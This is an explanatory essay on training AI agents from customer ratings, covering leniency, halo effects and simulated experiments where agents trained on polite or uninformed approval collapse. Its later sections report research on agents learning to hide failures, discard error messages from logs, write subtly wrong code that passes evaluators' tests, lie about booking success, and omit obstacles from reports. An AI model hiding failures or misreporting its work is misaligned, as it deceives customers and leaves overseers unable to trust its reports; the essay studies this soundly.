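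Once high scores are normal, people take a merely good one as an insult. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver who posted a guide to the star ratings in his car. Beside four stars it said, "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". Uber later announced that riders would have to explain any rating below five, which makes a low score more work than a high one. A chat product that opens a questionnaire only after a thumbs-down also creates a little extra work for dissatisfied users.

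### Whether customers spare software

Several of these causes apply only when the one being rated is a person. A language model has no career that a low rating could damage, and the mostly negative comments in chat logs are consistent with users having little sympathy for it. In the inequality above, *c* would be close to zero, and customers should be more candid with an agent than employers are with freelancers.

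The logs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. *WildFeedback* counts requests such as "revise it" as dissatisfaction, but users have to make such requests to get a better answer. Someone who asks for three revisions may still leave five stars. The research on human raters also found that leniency depends on who the rater believes will be affected, and a support agent with a human name and a friendly manner may leave customers unsure who that is. Customers can also be lenient for reasons other than sympathy, such as when they thank an agent for work that they don't know has failed.

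The best guess is that ratings of agents contain less deliberate kindness than ratings of people, and vary more with how human the service appears. Developers should not assume the effect is the same size as in the workplace studies, but they need to know when leniency of any size would mislead training.

### When leniency cancels out

Write the rating that customer *i* gives to attempt *j* as

$$R_{ij} = q_j + \ell_i + e_{ij},$$

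where *q*ⱼ is the true quality of the attempt, ℓᵢ the customer's leniency (negative for a severe customer) and *e*ᵢⱼ random noise. If one customer rates two attempts at the same task, the difference is

$$R_{i1} - R_{i2} = q_1 - q_2 + (e_{i1} - e_{i2}).$$

Leniency doesn't affect the result when the same customer compares two attempts. A customer who adds a star to everything adds it to both, so their comparison is as good as a strict customer's.

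Agents normally do each task once, so the comparison is between different customers, *i* and *k*:

$$R_{i1} - R_{k2} = q_1 - q_2 + (\ell_i - \ell_k) + (e_{i1} - e_{k2}).$$

When different customers rate the two versions of the agent, the difference between their ratings also reflects how lenient each customer is. If the company assigns customers to versions at random, leniency averages out over many ratings, but the company needs a larger sample. With a standard deviation of 1 star for leniency and 0.5 for noise, the variance of the difference between two ratings is 2.5, compared with 0.5 when the same customer rates both versions. The company therefore needs five times as many comparisons for the same precision. Statistical methods can reduce that number by estimating how lenient each customer is.

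Random assignment does not help when the behaviour itself changes the leniency. Averaged over many ratings, the difference between two versions approaches

$$(q_1 - q_2) + (\bar{\ell}_1 - \bar{\ell}_2),$$

where each ℓ̄ is the average leniency that the version meets among the customers who respond. Suppose version 1 reports plainly that a refund failed, and its work merits 3 stars. Version 2 merits 2.5 but apologises so charmingly that customers add 0.8. Version 2 scores 3.3, and training will favour it however many ratings arrive. Even a single customer who tried both versions would prefer the wrong one. The same bias appears if version 2 makes no one kinder but leads the harsh customers to leave without rating. Missing ratings and lenient ratings thus enter the sum in the same place.

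Even when all customers are equally lenient, their leniency still does harm if the developer fine-tunes on approved attempts, because that method selects attempts by a fixed threshold instead of comparing them. If the developer keeps every attempt rated four stars or more and all customers rate one star too high, work that deserves three stars enters the training set. KTO has the same weakness at its cutoff between good and bad labels.

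### The cost of scores bunched at the top

Even when a customer is equally lenient toward all work, the leniency distorts comparisons once ratings reach the top of the scale. If two pieces of work deserve 4.2 and 4.8 stars and the customer adds one star to each, both receive five, and the difference is lost.

Approval rates show how expensive this becomes. To tell whether customers approve of one version of an agent more often than another, a developer needs roughly

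$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

ratings per version, where *p* is the average of the two approval rates and *d* the difference between them. The 16 comes from the usual demands of an experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If good work gets approval 90% of the time and bad work 30%, then *p* is 0.6, *d* is 0.6, and about 11 ratings of each version are enough. If lenient customers approve of good work 95% of the time and bad work 85%, *p* is 0.9, *d* is 0.1, and the developer needs about 144.

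Mild leniency has a much smaller effect. If the approval rates again start at 90% and 30%, and 28.4% of displeased customers approve anyway, the rates become 93% and 50%, and the number of ratings needed rises only from 11 to 18. The 28.4% figure is the share of employers on the labour platform who publicly gave more than four stars despite their worst private verdicts. If 80% of displeased customers approve, the rates are 98% and 86%, and 82 ratings are needed.

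These are counts of ratings, and most customers don't leave one. If 7% of customers respond, each version needs about 2,060 completed refunds to get 144 ratings. A large company may handle that many in a morning, but it will need far longer to collect enough ratings for one rare kind of refund, and a small shop may never collect enough.

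## How one overall impression colours every score

People's overall impression of a worker usually influences the scores they give for particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. This limits what a developer can learn by asking customers for more than a single star rating, such as separate scores for accuracy, speed and courtesy after a refund. Customers who like a polite agent may score it high on accuracy even though it breaks the returns rules, so the developer can't tell from the scores that training should improve its accuracy.

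### Army officers and a Belgian lecturer

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in a 1920 paper, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, which looked at how superiors in the American army graded officers on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The encyclopedia entry *Halo effect* quotes average correlations between three raters' grades for physique and their grades for intelligence (0.31), leadership (0.39) and character (0.28). *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports that eight judges' ratings of general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 with their ratings of flying ability. Thorndike thought such correlations "too high and too even", meaning that they were large for qualities with little in common and varied little from pair to pair.

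Correlations alone can't prove this, though, because fit soldiers may really have been better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by changing the impression while keeping the qualities fixed. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion with students. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

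On an eight-point scale, students' average liking for the instructor was 5.48 after the warm version and 3.18 after the cold one. Most of the warm group found his appearance appealing, while most of the cold group found it irritating, and ratings of his mannerisms split the same way. About half of the warm group liked his accent, and nearly everyone in the cold group disliked it. He might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. This check is convincing for appearance and mannerisms, but a silent film can't rule out a change in his accent.

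The students did not notice that their liking for him had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked said it had not. Students who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking customers on the rating form to judge each quality separately is therefore unlikely to help much, since they probably think they already do.

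An overall impression of someone can affect how people judge their work, as well as their looks and accent. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students marked an essay higher if they believed that an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had heard that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than students who had heard that he was cold did. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, a review of consumers' product ratings, suggests that consumers may also score well-known brands too favourably on individual qualities. It reports conflicting evidence on whether the halo effect shrinks as people get to know a product, so regular users of an assistant may be no better than new ones at judging its qualities separately.

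### The make-up of a job rating

If several people rate the same worker on several qualities, a researcher can estimate why the scores differ. Agreement between raters suggests they are responding to the worker's performance. If one rater's scores for different qualities rise and fall together but do not match other people's scores, the cause is that rater's own view. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, made these estimates for two groups of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. For each manager, two bosses, two colleagues, two subordinates and the manager gave ratings on three kinds of performance.

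The raters' idiosyncrasies accounted for 62% of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ) in one group and 53% in the other. The managers' actual performance, general and specific together, accounted for 21% and 25%. Random error made up 11% and 18%, and the rater's position as boss or subordinate contributed a little. On these figures, a rating depends more on who gave it than on how the manager performed. But the idiosyncratic part is broader than halo, because it also includes leniency. A boss who scores everyone high and a boss who is fond of this one manager both give the manager three high scores.

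The raw correlations show the lack of separate information most clearly. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) analysed ratings of 22,420 managers. Scores that one rater gave for different qualities correlated at 0.81 on average. Scores from two raters correlated at only 0.21 when they rated the same quality, hardly more than the 0.15 when they rated different qualities.

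Psychologists disagree about the shares. Hoffman and colleagues argue that Scullen's method overstates performance's share when the rater's position matters a lot. They attribute 55% of the variance to individual raters, 22% to position, 7% to specific qualities and under 4% to general performance. They also doubt that the raters' share is all bias, since two people may see different sides of the same manager. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, used a method that accounts for which rater scored which managers. After they averaged the scores on the questions about each quality, raters accounted for only about 17% of the variance in one sample and 6% in the other, while general performance accounted for 27% and 38%.

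Estimates of the rater's share range from 6% to 62%, so Scullen's figure is not a settled estimate for AI agents. The finding that separate qualities add little has held up. In Jackson and colleagues' samples, specific qualities explained 1% to 3% of the variance, although broad groups of qualities explained about 10% in the one sample that included them.

These idiosyncrasies, like differences in leniency, average out over many ratings, so training mainly reinforces whatever improves most customers' impression of the agent.

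### Adding up the scores

Suppose a customer scores *K* qualities, and write the score for quality *k* as

$$S_k = t_k + h + e_k,$$

where *t*ₖ is the part specific to that quality, *h* the impression that all the scores share and *e*ₖ random noise. The simplest reward is the sum of the scores:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k + K h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k.$$

The sum of *K* scores includes each specific part once and the overall impression *K* times. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, a correlation of 0.81 between scores means that the shared impression accounts for 81% of each score's variance. In the average of three such scores, it accounts for 93% of the variance, because averaging partly cancels the specific parts and the noise but not the impression.

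Suppose that training can improve the refund agent in two ways. It can teach the agent to check the returns rules more carefully, which adds 0.4 stars to the specific part of the accuracy score because customers run into fewer mistakes. Or it can make the agent's messages warmer, which adds 0.2 stars to the specific part of the courtesy score and 0.3 to the shared impression. Warmth is easier for a language model because it takes only a few different words, whereas a proper check takes the right tool calls in the right order. Even so, assume that both improvements require the same amount of change to the model.

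| Change to the agent | Accuracy | Speed | Courtesy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful checks | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Warmer messages | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

A small training step typically changes each behaviour in proportion to how much it raises the reward. Here 73% of the change (1.1 parts in 1.5) goes into warmth. The accuracy score still rises by about 0.33 stars per unit of change, but two thirds of that rise comes from the warmer messages. A developer watching the three scores will see them all improve and may well conclude that the agent has become more accurate.

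A form with only the accuracy question would have favoured the checks, by 0.4 to 0.3. Adding questions about speed and courtesy reversed the order, and two more about clarity and thoroughness would widen the gap to 0.4 against 1.7. The result does depend on the numbers. If customers who met fewer mistakes also formed a better impression, by 0.1 stars, the checks would be worth 0.7 on the three-question form, and with a boost of 0.3 they would win. Halo does the most damage when customers can't see the improvement in the work, as with a check that prevents an error they would never have noticed. (Economists have a general model of workers who divide their effort among several tasks, and this is a small case of it.)

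### How much of the agreement is real

Some workers really are better at most things, so the shared impression can partly reflect the quality of the work, which the example ignores. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of research on how ratings of different qualities correlate, and tried to remove halo and three other kinds of measurement error. A general factor, meaning a tendency to do well or badly at everything, still accounted for 60% of the variance. Halo had inflated the correlations by 33% in supervisors' ratings and 63% in colleagues'. On these estimates, much of the correlation that worried Thorndike reflected real differences in performance, though halo exaggerated it.

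The same probably goes for agents. If the refund agent picks the wrong order at the start, its answer will be wrong, the customer will wait longer and the conversation will become tense. The low scores for accuracy, speed and courtesy then all result from one real failure.

Critics of halo research also doubt that highly correlated scores are a sign of a bad rater. To test this, researchers need a standard of accuracy. For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, 14 experts watched taped performances in two jobs and rated each performer on several qualities. The experts agreed closely, so their average ratings could serve as the true scores for judging the accuracy of 146 students who rated the same tapes. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants and compared measures of accuracy with the usual signs of bad rating, including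 halo and leniency. The average correlation was 0.05, which suggests that a rater with highly correlated scores is about as likely to be accurate as any other.

In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt argued that every main element of the traditional idea of halo was wrong or doubtful, including the belief that halo does harm. They asked applied researchers to stop using halo measures as outcomes, because the measures mix real correlation with error. Balzer and Sulsky had already complained in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (1992) that the field had no agreed definition of halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* argues that halo can be present even when correlations look too low, if raters are inaccurate in other ways.

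Halo seems to depend more on the situation than on the person, so there is little reason to expect that a developer could find the customers who are prone to it and discount their scores. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, report a laboratory study in which raters' halo on one occasion correlated at only about 0.2 with their halo on another when they watched different behaviour.

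Subtracting the overall impression from each score is not a safe remedy either. If a developer in the refund example subtracted the average of the three scores from each one, careful checks would raise the adjusted accuracy score by 0.27 and warmer messages would lower it by 0.07, as the developer would want. But a repair that made the agent 0.4 stars better on all three qualities would leave every adjusted score unchanged. *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* objects to a similar method for job ratings because it removes some real differences in performance along with the error.

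These criticisms are strong against studies that infer a halo effect from correlations, but much weaker against Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, in which changing the lecturer's manner also changed his other scores. A developer can copy that design by having the agent report completed refunds in either a plain or a warm tone, chosen at random for each customer, with the content otherwise the same. If the accuracy scores differ between the two groups, tone is affecting them.

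### What people reward in AI answers

Nobody has run such an experiment on a large scale with agents, but PRISM, a large public dataset of chatbot ratings from late 2023, gives some idea of what to expect. Participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held several conversations, in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people.

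They built a text measure for each of seven surveyed qualities. For helpfulness, it was how closely the answer's meaning matched the request, and for factuality, how many numbers and capitalised words the answer contained. They also measured five features that the survey had never mentioned. Comparing answers to the same message, and allowing for which model wrote them, they found that length had the strongest link to the score:

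| Feature of the answer | Asked about in the survey? | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Closeness to the request | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few defects) | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes | +0.05 |

The model and the position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in scores. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five unmentioned features instead raised it to 23.1%, so the unmentioned features mattered at least as much as the text measures. With both sets included, about three quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

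Some of the results look like a halo effect. Participants also rated the answer they had chosen on each quality. They rated longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful and more creative. But the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no link to how factual an answer seemed. Across the 21 models, average ratings for different qualities correlated at 0.92.

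But a long answer may contain more facts, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Participants rated the separate qualities only for their chosen answer, after the whole conversation, and most of those ratings were high. A model that is better overall would also score well on every quality. The data therefore can't show whether the ratings reflect a halo effect or good judgment. People may also have liked the length itself, without it changing their view of anything else.

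Other results suggest that a single impression doesn't decide every score. When participants explained their choice, the importance they gave to a quality followed their rating of the answer on that quality and had little to do with their other ratings. Participants who cared more about a quality also gave higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. This link disappeared when Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. People seem to tell qualities apart to some extent, even if length and layout influence how they perceive them.

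Asking people what they value was still of little practical use. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would score higher in 65.8% of cases, and adding participants' stated priorities did not detectably improve it. Their comments in earlier conversations were slightly more useful. Participants who had asked for shorter answers later gave less credit for length, but using such comments raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better general model that used no personal information.

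## How failed work earns a good rating

Customers sometimes approve of work that failed altogether. Some know that it failed and are being polite, as when a shopper thanks an agent for trying and says they will look elsewhere. Others don't know, as when an agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund has gone through and the customer has no way to check. A developer can limit the harm from politeness by reading reactions more carefully, but that doesn't help when customers don't know the work failed, because they are sincerely pleased.

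### The share of approved work that succeeded

Suppose an agent completes a share *s* of its tasks. Customers approve of a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The share of approved attempts that truly succeeded is then

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)\,b}.$$

Kongsilp gives some values for *a* and *b*. In a simulated customer-service test, a small model classified the endings of 292 conversations by whether the customer had clearly approved. It detected approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures on retail tasks, and after 6% of successes and 30% of failures on airline tasks. If the agent completes 20% of its tasks, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 68% of the approved retail attempts succeeded, but only about 5% of the approved airline attempts did.

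At the airline rates, a developer would do better to pick training examples at random than by customer approval, since 20% of random picks would be successes. This is probably partly because the agent should refuse the customer's request in some airline tasks, and few customers thank an agent for refusing. The rates are rough, because the model found only 34 approvals in all 292 conversations, 20 of them after failures.

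Dividing approved successes by approved failures shows what approval adds:

$$\frac{\text{approved successes}}{\text{approved failures}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

Approval helps only if customers approve successes more often than failures, and the ratio between the two approval rates must be much higher for a weak agent. For 90% of approved attempts to be real successes, customers must approve successes 2.25 times as often as failures if the agent completes 80% of its tasks, and 36 times as often if it completes 20%. Training can also make the problem worse from one round to the next. If false approvals lower the retail agent's success rate from 20% to 5%, the share of real successes among its approved attempts falls from 68% to 30%, even if customers' approval rates for successes and failures stay the same.

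Politeness and ignorance both raise *b*. Let *k* be the share of failures that customers notice and *p* the chance that a customer who noticed approves anyway. If customers who missed the failure approve as often as they do after a success, then

$$b = kp + (1-k)\,a.$$

If an agent succeeds half the time, with *a* = 60%, *k* = 50% and *p* = 20%, then *b* is 40%, and 60% of the approved attempts succeeded. Never mistaking politeness for approval would raise that share to 67%. Letting every customer see the result would raise it to 75%, even if they stayed just as polite. If no customer can see the result, *b* equals *a*, and approved attempts are no more likely to have succeeded than the others.

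### Training every night on accepted attempts

Kongsilp mainly studied how a mixture of real and false successes affects an agent that keeps learning from it. The experiments consisted of 127 separate runs, each lasting 14 days to a year of simulated time, with language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each day the agent attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted in words. A judge chose which attempts became lessons. Overnight, a program fine-tuned a small add-on to the model on those lessons and recent earlier ones.

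Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product, browses and buys. The shop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counted anything below 0.5 as a failure. The agent also took a regular exam on 50 requests that it never practised, scored from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing lessons, with five runs for each, although one run that relied on the agent's own judgment crashed:

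| What chose the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The agent's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The agent's own judgment, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 |

This user called a purchase perfect only when it was fully correct, and often said nothing. As a result, no failed purchase received the error-free verdict, but the agent got at most seven lessons from it in two weeks. Three of the five runs with this verdict reached 54 to 61, and the other two barely improved.

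Agents that judged their own work learned quickly at first. After a week, they averaged 55 when judging without the user's words and 45 when judging with them, compared with 62 for agents trained on the true outcome. By day 14, each of the nine self-judging runs scored lower than it had on day 7. Kongsilp then let five agents that judged themselves with the user's words continue for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting score by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. An agent trained on the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. Three other designs for the add-on, which limited or protected what it had learned, did not prevent the decline.

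Between 17% and 47% of the self-judging agents' lessons were failures, which probably explains some of the decline but not all of it. Among these runs alone, those with more failures in their lessons did only slightly worse. In runs with any other judge, including the true outcome, the agent tried again after a rejected attempt, and training also used the pair of attempts. The self-judging runs lacked this step, so the gap between them and the runs trained on the true outcome may not come entirely from the judging.

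The agent mostly learned one narrow skill, pressing the "Buy Now" button. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The agents whose scores collapsed had mostly stopped pressing the button. A few bad examples might do less damage to a skill that takes longer to learn.

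### Shoppers who thank the agent for trying

Kongsilp's alternative to self-judgment was a separate small model that read only the user's request, next move and words. This model stayed fixed while the agent learned, so the agent could not change the standard. It could also give no verdict when a reaction was unclear. Its first version worked tolerably with the simple user in the early experiments, who reacted to each outcome with a fixed kind of sentence. Four of the five agents were at 34 to 59 on day 14, after at most seven lessons each.

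Kongsilp then made the simulated user more lifelike. When the agent bought nothing, the user now gave up politely about half the time, and a larger language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote each reaction. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The shopper said that was perfectly fine, thanked the agent warmly for trying, and left. The second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, and the failed attempt was used to train the agent.

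Three of the five agents trained with this reader fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. Each had learned from one to three such polite farewells. The other two reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 of agents trained on the true outcome. Once the three had stopped buying, they had little but failures to learn from, and these made up at least 96% of their lessons over the two weeks. In a second version of the nightly training, each lesson counted once, however many steps it took, and the agent trained only after five new lessons. Two of five agents still ended up at 3 or below.

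A third version of the reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It no longer counted thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance or leaving without comment as clear verdicts. On recorded reactions from the previous experiment, the share of polite farewells and polite complaints that it classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The stricter check also missed more real approvals, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

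A rough calculation suggests why the difference mattered so much on the first night. An agent that buys something on a fifth of 30 tasks leaves about 24 shoppers with nothing, and about 12 of them give up politely. With an error rate of 15.8%, the reader counts about two of those 12 failures as successes each night, while at 1.0% it does so about once every eight nights. Agents that relied on any version of the reader received at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could make up most of their training. Seven of these 20 agents learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

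This first-night comparison is better evidence than Kongsilp's headline correlation, because all the agents were about equally unskilled that night. The headline figure is a rank correlation of −0.81, across 97 two-week runs, between the share of failures among an agent's lessons and its final exam score. But an agent that has already collapsed can only produce failures, so failed lessons are a result of low skill as well as a cause of it.

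With the stricter reader, four of five agents scored 53–60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after a single polite farewell on the first night. Kongsilp had planned to stop at day 14 but extended the runs to 60 days. The other four agents' scores then fell steadily, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, about the same as the self-judging agents. Agents trained on the true outcome still averaged 62.

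False approval can't explain this decline, because failures made up only 2% to 10% of these four agents' lessons. The agents may have had too little to learn from. They got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for agents trained on the true outcome, and learned nothing from almost nine tenths of their good attempts because the shopper never gave a clear yes. However, some agents in the earlier experiment kept their gains with even fewer lessons, though only for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests limiting an agent trained on the true outcome to two lessons a day to see whether having so few lessons is enough to cause the decline.

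A larger reader may not solve the politeness problem either. Kongsilp trained the later versions to imitate Qwen3-32B, a model about 50 times their size. That model classified about half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had generated them. It is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may read tone better. The stricter reader's improvement should also be discounted somewhat, because its instructions contained an example almost identical to the farewell that its predecessor had misread.

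### Customers who sincerely thank the agent for failing

The shopper in WebShop knew whether the purchase was right. In Kongsilp's last experiment, which used the public benchmark τ²-bench, the agents handled customer service for a simulated airline and shop. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who saw the conversation but not the database of bookings and orders. Customers often thanked the agent when it had used the wrong payment method, broken a company rule or missed a detail. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

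The strict reader classified such reactions correctly, since the customers were satisfied. But only 89 of the 444 conversations it accepted over 30 days had succeeded, so 80% of the lessons were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. The reader also accepted only 10% to 20% of the real successes. A company that relied on customers' thanks, without auditing any conversations against the database, would have seen only that these customers were satisfied.

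The agents also took exams on new tasks, including some for a telephone company, which they never practised. The larger model's average scores, in percent of tasks completed, changed as follows over the 30 days:

| Exam | Trained on the true outcome | Trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28 → 35 | 25 → 2 |
| Retail | 11 → 6 | 11 → 3 |
| Telephone company | 32 → 10 | 33 → 8 |
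| All tasks | 23 → 13 | 23 → 4 |

Training on the true outcome also lowered the overall score, so false approval can't explain all of the fall in the other column. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where these small models succeeded most often. Kongsilp suspects training narrowed the model towards what it already did well. There was no run without training for comparison. With only three runs in each column, the final difference across all tasks is not statistically significant.

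The airline result is clearer. All three agents trained on the true outcome ended at 35%, while the three trained on reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. One of the agents trained on reactions completed 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days but fewer than 1% by the fourth week, while its conversations grew from about 15 turns to 22. The smaller model did better when trained on reactions than on the true outcome, ending at 15% compared with 13% across all tasks, apparently because it learned from so few conversations.

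These results are good evidence that when customers can't see the outcome, even a correct reading of their thanks can fill the training data with failures. They are much weaker evidence of how much this would harm a commercial agent, because all the customers were simulated and the models were tiny by current standards. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks, 97% of its approved attempts would be real successes at the retail rates above, but only 44% would be at the airline rates. Better agents may also fail in ways that customers are less likely to notice, which would raise *b*.

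### Training when people see only part of the work

Kongsilp's agents mostly forgot how to do the work, as one would expect if they imitated failures. Reinforcement learning can have a different effect, because it searches for whatever people rate highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favours when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. In RLHF, people compare attempts and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

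Each attempt has a true value *G*. The person judging it sees only some evidence, such as a log or a message, and forms a belief about what probably happened. Averaging the true values over that belief gives the apparent value, *G*obs. Training increases the average of *G*obs, because the comparisons contain nothing else. For each attempt, Lang and colleagues define an overestimate and an underestimate:

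$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if its average overestimate and average apparent value are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate and true value are both lower, meaning that the agent puts too much effort into proving that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who uses the whole weekly meeting to recount last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

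Suppose a refund agent's refunds go through 70% of the time, and a completed refund is worth 10 points to the customer. A failure that the agent reports is worth 0, since the customer can still call the bank. A failure that it hides is worth −5, because the customer waits for money that isn't coming. The customer can recognise a completed refund from its confirmation. After a hidden failure, the customer sees only a vague, friendly message and thinks there is a 60% chance that the money is on its way. A hidden failure therefore appears to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points.

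| What the agent does after a failure | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Hides it | 5.5 | 8.2 |

Training on the customers' judgments favours hiding failures, and the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2.7 points. Training would favour honesty instead if customers thought that more than two thirds of vague messages concealed a failure, because they would then judge a vague message to be worse than an honest report.

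When customers are too suspicious, training leads to overjustification, in which the agent spends more of their time proving its work than the proof is worth. Suppose a refund has succeeded and the agent can send either a short note or a long account of every step. With the short note, the true value is 10, but the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent did nothing, so the apparent value is 7. The long account removes all doubt but wastes customer time worth 1 point, so both values are 9. Training favours the long account because its apparent value is higher, which leaves customers 1 point worse off.

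Lang and colleagues proved that these two faults cover every case in which such training settles on the wrong policy, provided that what the person sees is completely determined by what happened. Their theorem compares a truly best policy that doesn't look best with a policy that looks best but isn't. The step from the definitions is short. On average,

$$\bar{G}_{\text{obs}} - \bar{G} = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}.$$

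The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true values is larger. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the policy that looks best must have a higher average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower average underestimate (overjustification), or both. Neither requires the model to intend anything, because the definitions concern only people's errors and the policies' values.

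Two small simulated tasks test the idea. In each, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. In the first, the agent can add a command that discards error messages, and it learns to do so if the simulated person seldom suspects this. As the person's suspicion increases, the agent switches to honest logging exactly at the calculated threshold. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so if the person is distrustful, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants.

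Knowing what people believe improves the training, but it can still fail. Lang and colleagues repeated the training with an algorithm that was given the simulated person's exact beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the installation task with discarded errors, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command. The developer therefore can't learn from people's choices how much they would mind the command in that case, even with unlimited comparisons.

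The theory also assumes that people weigh evidence consistently and that the developer has unlimited comparisons, so it can't predict how often a real agent will hide a failure. Its authors expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the theory. Their model leaves out the possibility that the agent itself tells people how things went. Customer service is probably worse in this respect, because a support agent writes nearly everything the customer sees. In a separate experiment, a simulated booking assistant trained on user feedback lied about its success.

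### Harder to catch after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides evidence that ordinary training can make people worse at spotting a model's failures. The study compared people's judgments of a model's answers, before and after RLHF, with the known correct verdicts. Other experiments had used rewards that researchers deliberately made easy to exploit, but Wen and colleagues used standard methods to test whether the problem would arise without anyone planning it.

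On programming tasks, evaluators could write their own tests for the model's code. After RLHF, the model produced partly incorrect programs that still passed all those tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually look for. Unlike a customer who can't see the payment system, the evaluators could inspect the whole program, but they still approved incorrect work.

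In the formula for false approval, *b* can therefore rise during training. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and customers approve of 80% of its successes and 40% of its failures (*b*), so that 67% of its approved attempts are real successes. If training teaches it to fail less noticeably and *b* rises to 60%, that share falls to 57%, even though the agent is no less capable. A developer who measured *b* once and kept correcting for that value would miss the change.

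Wen and colleagues also distinguish this accidental misleading from the kind that researchers deliberately train into a model. They found that methods that detect the deliberate kind don't reliably detect the accidental kind, so a developer can't validate a detector just by testing it on an agent built to deceive.

The models in that study are now old, but current ones still sometimes report their work incompletely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the summary of the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, describes these as "known obstacles". A customer who isn't told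 about such an obstacle has less reason to suspect that the work is incomplete.

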